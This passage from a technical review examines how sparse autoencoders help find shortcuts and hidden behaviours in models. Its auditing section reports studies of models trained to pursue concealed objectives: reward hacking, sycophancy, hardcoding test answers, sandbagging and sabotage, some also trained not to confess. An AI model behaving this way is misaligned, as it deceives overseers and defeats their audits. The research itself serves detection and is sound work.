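Yalavarthi and colleagues remove everything in the image vector that points in the selected directions, instead of setting latents to zero. This *projection* worked much better in their tests, probably because it also removes parts of the cue that other latents contain. But it also damages features in overlapping directions. In the two-neuron example, removing the whole direction for female words would shorten the nursing signal from 2 to 1.6, while setting the latent to zero would leave it at 2.

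Labelled examples make it easier to choose which latents to edit. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), measured how strongly each latent's activation correlated with a labelled cue and set the top 1% to zero. In their skin-lesion photographs, coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. With 25 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the same method raised it from 67.9% to 83.3% for a ResNet-50 and from 20.2% to 41.2% for AlexNet, an older network. Retraining AlexNet's last layer with the same labels worked better, reaching 58.4%.

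### Do the descriptions fit?

An auditor using SHIFT reads descriptions of the latents to decide which ones to delete, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong edit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions that other researchers had given to latents in larger models. Those researchers had called latents "reasoning features" if they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many words like "wait" and "let", so a latent that detects only those words would get the same label.

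Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, found the tokens that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, a rise in average activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations. They also tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each latent, which probably raises all of these figures somewhat.

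Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, then examined 248 of the latents that had passed. It proposed what each latent detected and looked for counterexamples to the claim that the latent detected reasoning. It wrote ordinary text that activated the latent, and it reworded real reasoning so that the latent barely activated. Some latents detected phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

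This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on a latent that everyone would agree was correctly named, so it's unclear whether any latent could pass. They also point out that a model may represent reasoning with many latents together. The insertion results don't depend on Gemini, and they are enough to show that many of these names overstated what the latents represent.

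A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue with strength 1 in one direction. The reasoning itself also has a total strength of 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 in each. Suppose too that the SAE has already learned all these directions, and only the strengths remain to be set. If the training loss uses the squared error, the best strength for a latent is its true value minus *λ*/2, or zero if the true value is less than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while most of the other directions are below 0.2 and disappear. By Ma and colleagues' formula, at most about 5% of the reasoning's squared strength survives. With 400 directions instead of 100, the limit is below 0.01%.

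Real SAEs also have to learn their directions, so these numbers are only illustrative. The tendency should help auditors find shortcuts like a pronoun or a mail server's name, which an SAE should represent well because they are concentrated in a few tokens. But the intended signal is often more diffuse, so the list of latents could consist mostly of cues even when the model also relies on something better. An auditor could also keep a latent called "academic writing" that detects only a few stock phrases.

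### Shortcuts inside the autoencoder

An SAE can also learn shortcuts from its training data when two concepts often occur together. Suppose one latent represents "female" and another "nurse", their directions are at right angles, and a text activates both at strength 1. The sparsity penalty then applies to a total strength of 2, but a single latent pointing halfway between them could reproduce the same activation at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. If most nurses in the training text are women, the SAE can lower its loss by building the female direction into the "nurse" latent, and the "female" latent then doesn't activate on texts about nurses.

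Researchers call this *feature absorption*. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that ends up covering only the short ones. The SAE can still reproduce the activations accurately, so its reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. If absorption occurred in an audit like SHIFT, the auditor would delete the "female" latent but keep the "nurse" latent, along with the gender information inside it. The low gender accuracy after retraining suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in Pythia-70M, but it could be for a cue that is more closely correlated with the intended signal in ordinary text.

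One remedy is to use a *Matryoshka* SAE, which arranges its latents in nested sets of increasing size and trains each set to reconstruct the activations by itself. The small sets have too few latents to give every special case its own, which encourages the SAE to use them for general concepts. Narayanaswamy and colleagues added a second remedy to this design. They replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...", so that words that usually appear together often appeared apart.

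With about 20 latents active at a time, their measure of freedom from absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B, out of 100. The effect on spurious correlation removal was less consistent:

| Latents active at a time | Pythia-160M, unmasked | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma-2-2B, unmasked | Gemma-2-2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
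| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

Masking helped considerably in four of the eight comparisons and made little difference in the others. The best score, 32.8, means ablation achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. The original SHIFT experiment achieved 86%, but it used SAEs throughout the model, while Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a single SAE with 4,096 latents. Masking also helped probes trained on the latents work on new kinds of data, although probes trained directly on the model's activations still did better.

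## Searching large models and their data for unknown shortcuts

The SHIFT auditors knew that gender was the shortcut before they inspected any latents. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder. One place to look is the training data, where a model picks up its spurious correlations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful here too, because they can turn any text into a list of concepts.

### A bag of learned features

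Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each text to a *reader model*, Llama 3.3 70B, and passed its activations through an SAE with 65,536 latents. An SAE gives every latent a separate strength at each token. To get a single list for the whole text, they kept each latent's highest strength:

$$v_i=\max_t f_i(x_t)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the reader model's activation vector at token *t*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of latent *i*. Suppose the text is "My dog ate the invoice". If a latent for pets has strengths 0, 3, 1, 0 and 0 on the five words, its entry is 3. If a latent for business documents has strength 2 on "invoice" and 0 elsewhere, its entry is 2.

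The result is in effect a bag-of-words with learned concepts as its columns. It discards the order of the concepts, but the reader model has already used word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" could activate different latents. A column can also represent a tone or style, which the written rules that UNMASK applied to RewardBench2 could not express.

The disadvantage is that the column names are guesses. A language model names each latent by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't and writing a short description of the difference.

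To search for correlations, Jiang and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was present in a text. They then scored every pair of latents by *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where *p*(*i*) is the share of texts that contain latent *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all the Croatian ones are among those 20. Chance would put both in 0.02% of texts, but the true share is 1%, which is 50 times as high. The score is ln 50 / ln 100 ≈ 0.85.

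Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues dropped pairs whose descriptions had similar meanings and looked at the rest.

Jiang and colleagues tested the search on planted correlations. They had a language model write ten texts that combined unrelated properties, and mixed these with 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The combinations were Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The search recovered these combinations. For comparison, they also gave all 1,000 texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations. Whether it found the planted ones depended on the order of the texts.

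On 5,000 real comments from CivilComments, the search linked offensive language to race, religion and gender. UNMASK's rules for the same dataset had missed "male" and "female". On the Pile, the search linked questions and answers to software. The texts behind this link looked like discussions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that is one of the Pile's major sources.

However, the score favours rare pairs. Suppose two latents each appear in half of the texts, and 80% of the texts with one also contain the other. A classifier could gain a lot from this link, but its NPMI is only ln 1.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.51. In one test, Jiang and colleagues looked only at pairs above 0.6, which would have excluded this pair.

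### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues then searched the data used to train Tulu-3, a language model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on example prompts and responses. This time they paired latents in the prompts with latents in the responses, using a sample of 10,000 examples. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses. This odd link came from maths problems whose answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find the link.

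To find what triggered the sentence, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five candidate features and gave them to Tulu-3. Tulu-3 produced the sentence, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model fine-tuned from the same base, never did. Tulu-3 was more likely to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a character. When both features were present, it sometimes also added the sentence to answers about programming.

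The search found a correlation in the data, and the new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned it. This is good evidence that the search can find a learned link that nobody had named. It doesn't show what happens inside Tulu-3, because all the latents came from the reader model.

It is less clear whether the link counts as a shortcut. The sentence came from a formatting instruction the dataset's creators gave to the model that wrote the answers, and Jiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Tulu-3 was meant to learn it. The best evidence of a shortcut is in the programming answers, where the model responded to incidental features of a maths problem although there was no maths. The sentence was also easy to find because it always has the same wording, so counting common phrases in answers to maths prompts would probably have found it too.

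Jiang and colleagues also used the latent lists to compare how different models answer the same prompts. LLaVA-Next is a fine-tuned version of the language model Vicuna-7B that also accepts images. Its answers contained stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna's did. Comparing one model with nine others took 3.5 million tokens of language-model processing with the SAE method and at least 25 million with methods that relied entirely on a language model. Most of the saving came from computing each list once and reusing it.

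A search like this can find only concepts for which the reader model's SAE has a latent. Descriptions were available for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, removed many latents for harmful content. An auditor searching for a cue that triggers harmful answers might need the removed latents.

### Would a simpler method have found it?

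In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with stronger alternatives. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. Some probes used up to 128 SAE latents, while others, including plain logistic regression, used the activations directly.

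For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. When the candidates included SAE probes, these did best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues take each latent's maximum over all the tokens. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that did this beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. The advantage came partly from using more of the text. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

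Classification accuracy isn't the main reason to use latents in an audit, because what an auditor needs is a readable list. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also looked at the single latent that best separated the classes in each task. The table gives some examples. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

| Task | AUC | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Text by ChatGPT or by a person | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
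| Headline from the Obama presidency | 0.78 | Strings of numbers |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.76 | Ungrammatical text |
| Sentence with the phrase "living room" | 0.99 | The phrase in English |
| Place in Italy | 0.99 | Italian things, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors" |

The punctuation latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to a real shortcut. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while people's texts more often ended in a space. The encoding made this cue especially easy to use, because the probes read only the last token. But logistic regression led to the same discovery, because the trained classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

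The grammar task comes from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences. Many sentences that the latent marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical but had been labeled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with only 13% in an earlier check, so some of the disagreements were probably the language models' mistakes. Logistic regression again revealed the same kind of errors. But where the vote and the label differed, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. This is likely because the regression had learned some of the errors from its training labels, while the SAE had trained without labels.

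The descriptions in the last two rows of the table could mislead an auditor. The "living room" latent looks like the intended signal, so an auditor would keep it. Yet its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. The Italian latent's description sounds like a cue unrelated to the task, so an auditor might delete the latent even though it was working as intended.

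Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that results like these don't count against using SAEs to discover things. In their view, SAEs do poorly when someone has already specified a concept and wants to detect it or change it, because other methods are better at that. They do well when the concept is the answer to the question, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" (One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite is their own earlier work on such questions.)

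The punctuation and grammar cases don't fit this division, because logistic regression led researchers to both problems even though nobody had specified them. But the regression had a label to predict. Finding the Tulu-3 link that way would have required labeling responses by whether they contained "I hope it is correct", which means already knowing the answer. The SAE search needed no label. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a regression combines everything it uses into one direction, while latents can separate several cues. SAEs are therefore most likely to be worth the effort when there is no label or when several cues are mixed together.

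### False discoveries among latents

Screening latents produces false alarms, as screening words or written rules does. If 32,768 latents were all unrelated to the label, about 1,600 would still appear to predict it by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Searching for pairs makes this worse, because 61,521 latents form about 1.9 billion pairs. Suppose that 1,000 latents each appear independently in 3 of 1,000 texts. About 4,500 of their 499,500 pairs will share at least one text by chance. A single shared text gives an NPMI of 0.68, which passes a threshold of 0.6. Requiring at least two shared texts would reduce the number of chance pairs from about 4,500 to about nine.

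Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a method from statistics for latents that seem to predict a label. Each latent gets a fake partner, called a *knockoff*. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the procedure generates them without looking at the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake latents together, and each real latent *j* gets a score:

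$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where *β<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of the real latent and *β̃<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of its knockoff. If a latent is useless once the others are known, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so *W<sub>j</sub>* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method uses the lowest threshold *t* at which

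$$\frac{1+\text{number of latents with }W_j\le -t}{\text{number of latents with }W_j\ge t}\le q$$

and keeps every latent that scores at least *t*. On average, at most a share *q* of the latents it keeps should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the method kept 129 of the 512 latents it tested. The ratio stays below 0.1 only if at most 11 latents scored as far below zero as those 129 scored above it.

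The test doesn't show that the other 75% carry no information about sentiment, as Enkhbayar concludes. A latent can fail the test because there are too few data to detect its effect, or because another latent carries the same information, as the mail server's name and "relay" do. The guarantee also depends on realistic knockoffs, but these were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, while an SAE latent is usually zero on many texts. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, a selection that probably left out any rare cue.

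This method can shorten the list of latents that an auditor has to judge, but even a perfect version would not identify shortcuts. It filters out false discoveries, which are latents with no real link to the label. A shortcut depends on a link that is real in the training data, so the punctuation latent should pass the test.

Latents can also miss examples of the concept they seem to represent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model texts that activated a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated it. In an SAE with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 easiest to interpret activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. When people compared 62 of the texts that had not activated the latent with the originals, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, close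 to the 83% for texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more latents, so a bigger SAE may offer more concepts but detect each one less reliably. If a latent misses half of the texts with a cue, a search of the data using it will underestimate how common the cue is.

Someone still has to decide which of the remaining latents belong to the task. In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this, based on the passages that activated each latent most and written guidelines on what the classifier shouldn't use. They then penalised the classifier during training for weights that resembled the rejected latents' directions. They report that this helped classifiers generalise on three tasks: detecting toxic chats, predicting which answers people prefer, and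 diagnosing disease. The method saves people from reading passages for thousands of latents, but a misleading set of passages could still lead to a wrong decision. For example, the passages for the "living room" latent wouldn't suggest that it fails in French.

### Blind audits

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it. This is a harder version of the trials in which researchers planted words or hospital tags and checked whether attribution methods highlighted them, because the auditors have to propose the answer themselves.

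*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known 2025 game in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four human teams look for a model's hidden objective. The objective was *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model's makers had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the teams found it.

A game with human teams can't be repeated once the players know the answer, and testing one model gives little evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and used an AI agent as the auditor. The models covered 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, showing a subtle preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, on example conversations or on documents that described it. The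 researchers then trained each version not to confess, also in two ways.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 attempts. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
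| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answering from fixed opening words, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

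The SAE tool did help with one behaviour, a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. In the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts without additional tools and 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws. But with each of three other tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 attempts.

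In another case, the SAE tool produced a useful hint that the agent failed to use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The tool listed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may make better use of such hints.

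The behaviour most like a shortcut was "contextual optimism", because it depended on a cue, the user's employer. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when the model generated the user's messages as well as its own, because some of the generated users said they worked at Anthropic.

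The failure probably occurred because the SAE tool recorded activations on 50 general questions about the model. If none of them mentioned an employer, the cue was never there to activate a latent. An auditor who hasn't thought of a cue may choose inputs that lack it. Searching the training data avoids this problem, because the cue has to appear there often enough for the model to learn it.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The results for models trained on conversations are probably more relevant to shortcuts, because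 models also learn shortcuts from examples rather than from documents that describe them.

SAEs also gave inconclusive results for detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied them after a blind audit that hadn't used them and found some suspicious latents, but its authors disagreed about whether these would have helped the audit.

Developers also audit their own models before release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4 for tendencies such as sycophancy and hidden goals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and didn't flag the two harmless ones. The three saboteurs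 hadn't been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test.

These audits look for harmful aims, and methods that find those may not find shortcuts. Sabotage is alarming once someone sees it, but a model that relies on a full stop gives ordinary answers, most of them correct, and has no goal to reveal when questioned.

### What other models don't have

An auditor who reads a new model's latents doesn't know which ones are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address this by comparing the model with several others. They first train one SAE on the activations of four models reading the same text, so that each latent has a direction in every model. This shared set of latents is the atlas, and people need to interpret it only once. To audit a fifth model, they keep the latents fixed and fit a linear map *D* from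 the latents' strengths *z* to the new model's activations *h*:

$$h=Dz+r$$

The remainder *r* is whatever the atlas can't reproduce. A second SAE, trained only on *r*, gives a list of latents for things the four reference models don't seem to share.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and held out first Mistral and then Qwen to audit. They used fine-tuning to plant three odd objectives in each audited model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The top-ranked latent of the second SAE corresponded to the planted objective in all six runs of the ranking test. Changing the model's activations through that SAE stopped the planted behaviour for every objective in both models. On Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a *crosscoder*, which learns shared latents for a pair of models.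 Neither recovered the planted objectives in the same way.

This is a much better result than SAEs achieved in AuditBench, but the tasks were different. AuditBench's agent had to work out and describe the behaviour, while Wu and Che knew what they had planted and could check where it ranked. The planted objectives were also unlike anything in the reference models, which suits a method that looks for differences.

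They also examined Qwen without planting anything. In the second SAE, they found a group of latents for political text about topics such as restrictions under emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order before individual rights. Strengthening or weakening these latents steadily changed how often Qwen refused prompts with political keywords and how often it framed issues in terms of law and order. Its answers to 100 unrelated prompts didn't change.

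So the latents affect Qwen's behaviour, but they may not represent a shortcut. Refusing a harmless question because it contains a political keyword would be a shortcut. But the developers may have wanted Qwen to frame politics in terms of public order, or Qwen may have picked this up from its training text. Wu and Che report only that Qwen differed from the four reference models on the prompts they used.

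The size of the remainder is also hard to interpret. The atlas did not reproduce 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations, compared with 31% to 41% for the four models it was trained on. But the other atlas, which was trained on Qwen, still did not reproduce 53% of Qwen's variance. Much of the remainder is therefore probably information that this kind of SAE reproduces badly, whether or not other models have it too.

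Planted objectives make these tests possible because the experimenters know what an auditor should find. But they are probably easier to find than shortcuts a model learns by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, while behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. A planted objective is also separate from the model's useful skills, so an auditor can recognise that it doesn't belong. A naturally learned shortcut helps the model give right answers during training, and its latents may look like part of the task, as the "living room" latent did.

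Comparison with other models can also miss natural shortcuts, because language models learn from much of the same text and may well learn the same spurious correlations. If all five models had learned to treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction, the atlas would reproduce that feature in the audited model, and the remainder would not contain it. The auditor would have to find it among the 65,536 shared latents, where nothing would mark it as unusual.
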